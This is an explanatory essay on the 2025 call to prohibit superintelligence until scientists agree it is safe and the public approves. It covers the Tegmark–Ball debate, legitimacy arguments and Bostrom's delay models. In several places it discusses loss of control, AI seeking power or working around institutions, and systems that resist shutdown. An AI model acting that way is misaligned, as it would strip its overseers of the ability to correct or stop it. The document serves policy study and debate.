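# Prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public approves: the case for and against

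## What the 2025 statement asks for and where it came from

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Some of the largest AI companies openly aim to build it. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, launched a one-sentence open letter asking for a ban on developing superintelligence.

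The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", "not lifted before there is" both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (the safety condition) and "strong public buy-in" (the public condition). A short paragraph of context contains the definition of superintelligence given above and lists the worries behind the call, which range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. FLI's stated purpose was to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

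The statement drew an unusual range of signatories. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell alongside Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. (FLI's web copy is dated March 2026, though the statement was launched in 2025.) The signatories also include a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, Richard Branson and Prince Harry.

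AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 names on the first day. One copy of the statement's own site shows 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The highest and apparently latest figure, 134,015, comes from a list of open letters that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) compiled after March 2026. FLI filters out spam and duplicates and confirms email addresses, so most of these signatories are probably real people. But because they chose to sign, the total is weak evidence of what scientists or the public think on average, which is what the statement's conditions depend on.

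### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI in March 2023 but is now far behind newer systems.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Control means being able to stop or correct a system, whatever its goals. The safety condition is worded "safely and controllably", so an aligned superintelligence that nobody could switch off would arguably fail it.

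Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It matters to any ban because each generation could shorten the wait for the next, leaving little time between a permitted system and a forbidden one. FLI now also seeks limits on recursive self-improvement itself. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), FLI's response to a joint statement by heads of state, called for immediate limits in September 2026.

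Most proposals for enforcement start from training compute. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, which takes a countable number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran continuously for 100 days. A compute threshold is a number of training FLOP above which a rule applies. Thresholds are attractive because regulators can apply them before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Their weakness is that better training methods need fewer operations to produce the same ability, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable systems through. The usual unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the amount of computing equipment that matches the performance of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Verification means the methods that parties to an agreement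 use to check that the others comply.

### Prohibition, moratorium and pacing

A prohibition is a legal ban on developing a technology. It may be permanent, or it may end when stated conditions are met. US senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A moratorium is a prohibition meant to be temporary, ending on a set date or when a condition is met.

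By these definitions, the 2025 statement asks for a moratorium with conditions but no end date, which would be a permanent ban in practice if the conditions were never met. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it a moratorium. Russell, who signed it, told FLI that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the safety condition well enough but leaves out the public condition, under which people could reject a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe.

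Pacing means slowing AI development, or making each step wait for checks, without prohibiting superintelligence. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that lab employees had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks people cannot prevent it permanently but can gain time to prepare, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

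Supporters of a prohibition tend to welcome pacing and ask for more. Aguirre (2026) did roughly this in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, which gave FLI's response to calls for pacing at the United Nations. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued more bluntly in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should ban superintelligence now, without waiting for "another warning shot".

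### How close the companies are

AI in late 2026 already outperforms most specialists at some kinds of work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill. QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) reported that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. Excelling at mathematics falls short of outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but AI is also taking over part of the work of building AI. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. In November, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) attacked the company for pursuing "AI that can build itself" in *Leading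 figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Meta also calls its goal superintelligence, but IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Rebrands AI as 'Superintelligence' Drawing Supervillain Climate Backlash* (2026) described Zuckerberg's aim as giving billions of people a "personal" one, which may be much less than FLI has in mind.

### Two statements from 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had earlier called for a more immediate measure. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to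 ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause already contained early versions of both 2025 conditions. It said that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

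The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley did not heed it, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thought six months far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. The 2025 statement moves some way towards Yudkowsky's position by replacing the six-month limit with conditions for ending the prohibition.

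The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* two months after the pause letter. The statement's single sentence calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It asks for no particular action, which is probably why the heads of the three leading labs, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, could sign it. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many leading players who had not signed the pause letter signed this one. The three labs kept building larger models afterwards. None of their heads is among the signatories FLI named when it announced the 2025 statement.

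In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator thezvi places the 2025 statement between the two earlier ones. It is more prescriptive than the extinction statement, which declared a priority, but doesn't demand that anyone stop work today, as the pause letter did. thezvi signed the extinction statement and the 2025 statement but not the pause letter, and now thinks the pause letter did harm. thezvi says opponents spent years using it to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI, as if they all wanted an immediate halt, and that it weakened the effect of the better statement that followed.

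The pause letter and the 2025 statement also differ in whom they address. The letter was directed first at a handful of companies and concerned a class of models they could identify. The statement asks for a prohibition, which only governments can enact, on something that did not yet exist. This makes the statement easier to sign, but it also makes it much harder to tell when anyone has violated the prohibition.

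### The conditions in the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Both conditions reappeared in March 2026 in a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 33 principles, grouped under five themes, also cover subjects such as child protection, monopoly and legal liability. According to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, a coalition wrote the declaration over several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The prohibition thus gained support from established membership organisations, whereas most signatories of the 2025 statement were individuals.

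The relevant principle, headed "No Superintelligence Race", keeps the prohibition and both conditions, but scientists must now agree that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", where the 2025 sentence had "will be done". The drafters may not have intended a difference, but the new wording is weaker if read literally. Scientists who agreed that a safe method exists but doubted that a company in a hurry would use it could accept "can" but not "will".

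Other principles go further than the 2025 statement. One prohibits systems designed so that they can self-replicate, autonomously self-improve or resist shutdown, and sets no condition for lifting the ban. Another requires "democratic support" for decisions about AI's role in transforming society and rejects unilateral decree by companies or governments, which is slightly more specific than the statement's "public buy-in".

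It is less clear how much the endorsements show about support for this one clause. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* describes its signatories as agreeing with "the spirit" of the principles. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions, on liability and competition, still need elaboration. The declaration has 33 principles, and a teachers' union that signed it may have cared most about the ones on children.

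### What the sentence leaves undefined

Definitions of superintelligence also differ. FLI's launch announcement defined it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the statement's "essentially all." Sanders and Casar set the bar lower still in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the White House now uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so it may be unclear what a politician who promises to control it is promising.

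The safety condition does not specify who counts as a scientist. Many of the people who know frontier systems best work for the companies that want to build the next ones, so they have a stake in lifting the ban, but excluding them would discard much of the expertise. It is also not obvious that computer scientists alone should judge whether superintelligence is safe, since FLI's list of worries includes unemployment and the loss of civil liberties.

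The statement doesn't specify what share of researchers would count as "broad" agreement, so it could mean two thirds of them or nearly all. It also doesn't specify how low the risk must be to count as "safely". thezvi, who supports the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks people can at best reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists might agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about whether it is acceptable, which is not a scientific question.

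The public condition does not specify whose approval counts. FLI released a poll of Americans with the statement, but the dangers the statement lists would also affect people in other countries. Approval might come from a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and it is unclear whether the prohibition would return if the public later changed its mind.

No institution is responsible for declaring that scientists agree or that the public approves. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst and critic of the statement, thinks that any body able to enforce such a rule worldwide would be dangerous in itself. One reply, in thezvi's summary, was that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power in this way.

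Ball's main objection was that he could not see how existing research would continue under an "until proven safe" rule. thezvi reads the ban narrowly, as covering only actions with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence, and argued in 2025 that its loudest opponents had little to fear because they did not expect superintelligence for years. That argument is less convincing now, because even a narrow ban covers more ordinary research as frontier systems get closer to superintelligence, possibly including experiments that safety researchers would need to reach a consensus.

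Some signatories and sympathisers think the vagueness is appropriate for a statement of this kind. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people first establish that they share a goal and then work out the plans. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. The comparison is also weak because the campaign against child labour set no conditions for lifting the ban. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had called for a permanent ban. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, because he had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. But any ban needs a definition of what it forbids, and one with conditions also needs somebody with the authority to end it.

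## Moral and political arguments about the two conditions

The safety condition and the public condition need separate defences, because someone could sensibly accept one and reject the other. The argument for the safety condition goes roughly like this:

1. Losing control of a superintelligence could do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Its developers would impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.
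3. In other industries that endanger bystanders, the maker has to show that a product is acceptably safe before the law allows it.
4. Developers of superintelligence should therefore have to show the same, and governments should forbid them to build it until they do.

### Who should have to prove what

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, defended most of these steps in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from late 2025. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark accepts learning from mistakes as long as society survives them. After people died in car accidents, for example, governments gradually added seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits. He thinks hydrogen bombs are already too dangerous for this approach and that superintelligence would be worse, since even a global nuclear war would probably leave some survivors.

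Lawsuits can't compensate for the largest harms. Ball generally wants courts to deal with harms as they appear, but he conceded that a company whose model helped cause a pandemic might owe a hundred trillion dollars, which no company could pay. After human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. Ball accepted that rare, enormous harms are a classic reason to make rules in advance, but he disputed that anyone had shown how AI would cause extinction. For biological weapons, he preferred rules on the physical steps, such as requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders.

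The claim about imposed risk comes from an older debate in philosophy. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguished risks that individuals mostly choose, such as eating a lot of saturated fat, from societal risks that others tend to impose on them, such as living near liquefied natural gas. Societal risks are more controversial because they involve less individual choice. Superintelligence would be an extreme case of societal risk because nobody could move away from it.

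Some of the people imposing the risk also think the danger is real. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Such statements are weak evidence of how large the risk is, but they matter morally because a developer who believes this can't plead ignorance later.

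It is hard to treat a right against risk as absolute. Driving to work slightly endangers strangers, and if every stranger could forbid such risks, almost nobody could do anything. One solution is to permit risks below some probability, but it is hard to justify any particular threshold. Another is to treat the right as a presumption that others may override if the risk is part of a fair system that also benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians, for example, accept some danger from cars and benefit from ambulances and deliveries. On this second view, showing that the risk from superintelligence is small wouldn't be enough. Developers would also have to show that the people they endanger, including those in countries with no AI industry, would get a fair share of the benefits, which the safety condition doesn't require.

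*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues from the precautionary principle, which tells governments not to postpone precautions merely because the science is uncertain. It concludes that people who want to build artificial general intelligence must show that the risks are manageable, and adds that this only allocates the burden of proof and prohibits nothing. Both steps seem too quick. Governments could accept the principle and still expect critics to produce the evidence of danger. Shifting the burden to developers takes a further argument, most obviously that the harm would be irreversible and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. And if developers can't yet meet the burden, a law that enforces it forbids them to build, which is what the 2025 statement asks for.

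The comparison with other industries is probably the weakest step. Tegmark said that a company has to calculate a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a nuclear reactor, and that drug makers have to satisfy scientists with no money at stake. He also said, wrongly, that thalidomide harmed over 100,000 American babies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve the drug, and nearly all of the ten thousand or so children it harmed lived in other countries. The true history supports his argument better than his version does, since Americans mostly escaped harm because a regulator asked for evidence before approving the drug.

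Ball replied that aviation regulators ask for many narrow demonstrations, for instance that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than proof that a plane won't crash. He couldn't see what the equivalents would be for a system as general as a frontier model. Tegmark thought regulators could set an overall target, such as flight hours between failures, and let companies work out how to meet it. But engineers know failure rates for aircraft because thousands of aircraft have flown, and nobody can measure how often superintelligences escape in the same way. Reactors are a better comparison because engineers can calculate the risk of a rare meltdown from the design, but they can do this only because they understand reactor physics far better than anyone understands large AI models.

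Another difference, which matters more for the statement's wording, is that drug law mainly restricts selling, while the 2025 statement prohibits development itself. A company can invent a drug and test it in stages long before approval. The statement's supporters have a reason to go further, since a system that nobody can control might do its damage during the test. Gain-of-function research, in which biologists deliberately make viruses more dangerous, is therefore a closer comparison than medicine, and Tegmark drew it too. Biologists need special facilities and prior approval for such work, but the rules let some dangerous research go ahead under containment, and it is not clear that the statement would do the same for AI.

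### Why the public should have a say

The public condition matters most if scientists do agree that superintelligence would be safe. One argument for it is that people may expose others to a serious risk only if those others consent. But asking eight billion people individually is impractical, and a single refusal would block the project forever. A vote is the natural substitute, but a majority's approval doesn't mean that the minority has consented. Applied strictly, the argument therefore requires everyone's consent, which is far more than strong public buy-in. If a majority vote is enough, it becomes an argument about democracy instead.

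*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) gives three circumstances that strengthen the moral case for making a decision democratically: it has costs or benefits for third parties, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the trouble of consulting them. Building superintelligence would clearly meet all three. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the political theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas for a similar principle, that people should have input into decisions that affect them. But input is less than a veto, so a government could hold hearings, consider what people say, and still allow superintelligence against the wishes of most citizens. That would satisfy the principle on a weak reading, but not the public condition.

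The stronger claim is that nobody may make a choice this large without the public's authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) surveys theories of legitimacy that might support this claim, although its own question is whether a superintelligence could ever legitimately govern. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that its use needs a justification they can all follow. Thomas Christiano held that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. A defender of the companies could answer that these theories are about governments, and that companies have always invented things without a vote. The strength of that answer depends largely on whether choosing to build machines that outperform everyone counts as exercising political power. This is plausible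 if the machines would determine who has work, who wins wars and who can enforce laws, but much less plausible if they would be one more useful product.

Companies also can't make up for a lack of democratic authority by being careful. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's constitution, a long public document on what its Claude models should value. The paper accepts that Anthropic decides thoughtfully and openly but denies that this amounts to democratic authorisation. It adds that when Anthropic's researchers had members of the public draft a constitution, the result put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than the company's own. So the public might well choose differently from a conscientious company. But choosing principles for a chatbot is very different from deciding whether superintelligence should exist, and the paper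 admits that the right mechanism remains unsettled.

Many signatories of the 2025 statement had objections that no safety test would resolve. Tegmark told Ball that some, including Steve Bannon, feared that American workers would end up living on handouts, and that faith leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still lead to both outcomes, and whoever controlled it might use it to dominate everyone else. Computer scientists have no special authority on whether people should want to live in such a world, so the safety condition alone would leave the decision to the wrong people.

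Requiring only public approval would be at least as bad. Voters could approve a system that nobody can control. Companies also have a strong incentive to sway public opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo recalled hearing colleagues at OpenAI say "We need to sell the public on AGI", according to thezvi. Medicine already combines the two kinds of permission, since a regulator must approve a drug as safe and the patient must still agree to take it.

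### Ball against Tegmark

Ball first objected to the words "until proven safe" in an October 2025 exchange on X, and he explained his objection more fully in the debate. He argued that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating. They have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a constrained setting. A ban on this work would stop them from gathering the evidence needed to lift the ban, while an exemption for an approved group would give that group a monopoly on the technology. Ball thought such a government cartel could itself be dangerous.

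This is a serious objection, and even some people who want a pause accept part of it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the abilities to make new AI capabilities safe, to measure the risk, and to hold back development when necessary. In these terms, Ball worries that holding back too early would stop progress on the first two. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival, but in his backup plan the leading companies stop just short of superintelligence and do safety research there, because systems at that level would be so useful for it.

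Still, the objection only works against a ban that also covers systems far less capable than superintelligence. Researchers could study today's models for years without building anything more capable, and Alexander also suggests using a pause to research alignment or to increase human intelligence. But they couldn't directly check that their methods work on a system smarter than they are. Either scientists would have to agree that superintelligence is safe based on theory and weaker systems, or someone would have to authorise a dangerous first test. The statement doesn't specify which, but any law based on it would need to.

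Ball's other main complaint was that a statute's definition of superintelligence might cover too much. He described a future model that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up many sciences, and was a better lawyer and programmer than anyone alive. He expected such a system by roughly 2030 and did not think it would pose the dangers Tegmark feared, but he worried that a statute would ban it. By late 2026 AI had come much closer to this description, at least in mathematics.

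Tegmark answered that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the harms society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, and require companies to show that a new system won't cause them. He expected this to change companies' incentives too. AI companies spend perhaps 1% of their budgets on safety, by his estimate, while drug companies spend far more because their drugs must pass trials before they can sell them.

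Ball noticed that this was now a proposal to license frontier AI, and he remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. That seems fair, because Tegmark's "FDA for AI" would enforce the safety condition but leave no role for the public condition once a legislature had created the agency. Cognitive Revolution, another podcast, also carried the debate. Its host had signed the statement but, in the introduction to *Superintelligence*, thought that needing the FDA as the standard analogy supported Ball's view that the statement would be hard to turn into good policy.

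Tegmark said the vagueness was deliberate. He had earlier drawn a comparison with child labour, but now drew one with laws against child pornography, where people first agreed that they wanted some kind of ban and experts then settled the age limits and other details. Scott Alexander, who had defended the statement on the same grounds in October, asked why the mechanism Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. According to thezvi, Ball granted that an analogy with the abolition of slavery made some sense but said he preferred practical, incremental work. These comparisons show that a movement can begin without a draft law. They are weaker evidence that a workable law exists, because legislators could settle on an acceptable age limit by compromise but could not discover how to test a superintelligence that way.

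Ball does want some rules. In an interview with Wiblin recorded a month before the statement came out, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% and supported transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and supervision of AI companies similar to that of banks. He opposed big early measures because regulation is hard to reverse and might lock in the wrong institutions. He argued that a person can bet privately on a view of the future but needs much more certainty to impose it on millions of others. The same standard counts against the developers, who would be imposing their own bet on everyone.

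Ball also predicted that a licensing body would expand its concerns beyond catastrophic risk. Judges asked whether a new model was likely to take over the world might vote 0–9 and let it through. But a panel of unions and other interested parties, asked whether it might eliminate jobs, could block a model that would do a great deal of good. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and said he would be happy to start with a single light requirement, a quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

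Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments did nothing, while Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Ball later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Shapira, who hosted the debate, concluded that their policy views simply follow from these numbers. But the numbers can't fully explain the disagreement. Even a 0.01% chance of extinction would mean about 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion, which would be a lot to accept without any advance check. Anyone who rejects such a check must also believe that it would fail or do more harm than it prevented, and Ball spent most of the debate arguing that.

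Ball's low estimate depends on superintelligence being less powerful than its critics imagine. He told Wiblin that AI would have to wait decades for new equipment and infrastructure before it could act widely in the physical world, and that an AI seeking power would do better by creating economic value, as corporations do. *what if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to a later essay by Ball, objects that he argues against an all-powerful AI when an AI would only need to be better than humans to be dangerous. The reply is right that the AI wouldn't need to be all-powerful, but it doesn't follow that any advantage over humans would be enough. Ball and Tegmark's underlying disagreement is about how large the advantage would be.

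### Progress, precaution and ignorant voters

A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology had ever met the two conditions, and listed fire, the printing press, cars, television and mobile phones. On this view, new inventions routinely cause moral panics, so requiring public approval would have stopped most of them. Tegmark's point about survivable mistakes partly answers this. Society could correct its mistakes with cars, so the fact that nobody demanded proof of safety in advance is weak evidence about a technology whose mistakes might be impossible to correct. The objection is more troubling for the public condition, because although regulators demand evidence that individual drugs and reactors are safe, few people think an inventor needs strong public support before inventing something safe. Supporters of the public condition therefore have to argue, as they do, that superintelligence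 is exceptional.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more general difficulty in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If people should avoid any action that might cause serious harm, they should often avoid inaction too, since it can also be deadly. A strong precautionary principle then forbids everything, and it seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the same trade-off in technology generally, where people overcome natural risks only by accepting technological ones. For superintelligence, the overlooked danger is that people die of diseases it might have cured.

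wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, takes this a long way. The post argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause might be hard to undo. AI advances because chips improve and because investors keep spending more. Chip improvement is slow and steady, but investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter" from which the field would struggle to restart.

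Tegmark's answer is that a ban on superintelligence needn't give up most of the benefits. Developers could keep building controllable tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars. If it then took 20 years to build superintelligence safely instead of three to build it dangerously, he would gladly wait. This works only if lawmakers can separate the tools from superintelligence, which is what Ball doubts. It also passes over people who are already ill, for whom 20 years is too long and whose deaths are irreversible as well. (Numerical estimates of what delay costs differ enormously.)

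However, Sunstein's objection doesn't by itself favour building superintelligence. He made an exception for cases where the worst outcome is disastrous and nobody can assign it a reliable probability. In those cases he accepted special precautions, provided that people also weigh the drawbacks of those precautions. wolajacy argues mainly against never building superintelligence, while the statement allows for building it later. An AI winter would be a real loss, but AI research has recovered from winters before. If wolajacy is right about momentum, a moratorium would also become easier to maintain, because investors would stop pushing against it. wolajacy's argument would be much stronger if the conditions proved impossible to meet, since the moratorium would then be permanent.

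A third worry is that a public veto would give power to people who know little about AI. Ball told Tegmark that America's founders distrusted raw democratic impulse and set up deliberative bodies to check it. That is a good reason to prefer a legislature's decision to a single poll, and the wording of the public condition allows a legislature to decide. The deeper reply comes from Christiano's theory. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that the argument from equality holds even if the experts are right about everything, because people have a claim to decide when their own lives are at stake.

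Deferring to experts also carries risk. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that experts have made mistakes before, and that for a non-expert the chance of another mistake may be the largest part of the risk. A citizen who can't follow the mathematics of alignment can still reasonably ask how often confident experts have been wrong. But the possibility of expert error gives ignorant voters better grounds for rejecting superintelligence than for approving it. If voters do know too little to judge, that is another reason to require scientific agreement on safety as well as public approval.

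The worry that one country's voters would decide for the world is harder to answer, because the argument from imposed risk applies across borders. If Americans may object to a risk that San Francisco companies impose on them, so may Nigerians. But if American voters refused to allow superintelligence in the United States, they would deprive other countries of possible benefits, whereas approving it would expose those countries to the danger. A national vote therefore seems adequate for keeping a domestic prohibition but not for lifting one. Enforcing the prohibition abroad would also require foreign agreement, and it is unclear what institution could legitimately gather it.

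### Resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the models. They reject the assumption that safety depends mainly on how fast AI capabilities improve. They note that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which leaves only the choice between hurrying and stopping. They also reject the opposite view, that existing jobs and institutions should be protected from technology and never change.

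Their alternative is a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, which they consider the most neglected. Resilience means society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Ball's plan for defending against engineered pandemics, as he described it to Wiblin, illustrates this approach. Under it, AI companies monitor how people use their models, DNA suppliers screen orders, public health agencies watch for new pathogens, and factories stand ready to make vaccines quickly. Any of these layers can fail, but an attacker has to get past all of them. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is a good reason not to rely on keeping them away from attackers.

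This approach has clear advantages because it doesn't require anyone to define superintelligence or reach a global agreement, and better defences against pandemics and hacking would be worth having even if superintelligence never came. But it only works if a disaster leaves someone able to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI behind the fear of an unrecoverable disaster. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, criticised the tendency to treat AI as "akin to a separate species", which is almost exactly how Tegmark described it to Ball later that year. Institutions will have time to notice problems and respond if AI is more like electricity, but AI might deliberately work around those institutions if it is more like a rival species.

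Some of this can be tested. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote in their first open-ended trials. They also see a widening gap between how agents perform on tasks with checkable answers and on messier ones. These findings are evidence against an imminent runaway in which AI improves itself without people. They are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, though much of that work may have been the checkable kind. If agents start to do open-ended research well, one of the main bottlenecks that resilience relies on will have weakened, and there may be little time left to write a prohibition.

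Governments could pursue both approaches. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. A prohibition on superintelligence would leave existing models in use, with their ordinary dangers, so governments would still need the vaccines and security patches.

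## Formal models of delay and of racing

Anyone who accepts the safety condition must think that the safety gained by waiting is worth the lives lost in the meantime. Nick Bostrom built a series of mathematical models of this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He found that, for people alive today, launching superintelligence fairly soon is often worth even a high chance of catastrophe. This shocked some readers, because Bostrom is a philosopher who did much to make extinction from AI an academic subject. He compares humanity to a heart patient who might die during surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most such deaths.

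### Launch now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of dying at about 0.07% a year, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of failure is x, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years when x is below about 97%.

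That figure depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, launching would be worthwhile only if the risk of death were below about 33%. The calculation also simply averages years of life across outcomes. At 97% risk, a person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying immediately, which counts as slightly better than 40 ordinary years. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying, and a later version of the model allows for this reluctance.

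### How long to wait

The choice becomes more realistic once safety research can reduce the risk. Let m0 be the share of people who die each year before a launch and m1 the share who die each year after a successful one. Let P be the probability that launching today would kill everyone, and suppose that research reduces P at a constant proportional rate r. Remaining life after a successful launch is then 1/m1 years on average. Per year of delay, waiting a little longer has three effects:

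1. People live through the delay, which is worth 1 year.
2. The risk falls by rP, which is worth rP/m1 years.
3. A share m0 of people die before the launch and lose what it would have given them, which costs m0(1 − P)/m1 years.

Waiting pays as long as the first two add up to more than the third. Multiplying everything by m1 and collecting the terms in P gives a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

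P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1400 and r = 10% a year, the launch point is about 19%. Starting from 50%, the risk takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. The formula in Bostrom's appendix is equivalent, but he counts 10% progress as a fall of exactly one tenth each year, which makes r about 10.5%. His launch point is therefore 18.6%, and his table gives a wait of 9.4 years. (A reader who recomputed the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found one misprint, a wait of 14.3 years that should be 31.4, but it doesn't affect this example.)

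A law that forbade superintelligence until the risk fell to 1% would delay it by about 39 years, or 37 by Bostrom's way of counting. The table below shows what each policy would mean for people alive today if the risk starts at 50%.

| | Launch now | Launch at 19% risk | Launch at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | none | 9.5 years | 39 years |
| Share of today's people who die while waiting | 0% | 21% | 62% |
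| Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch | 50% | 64% | 37% |
| Expected remaining life | 700 years | about 900 years | about 546 years |

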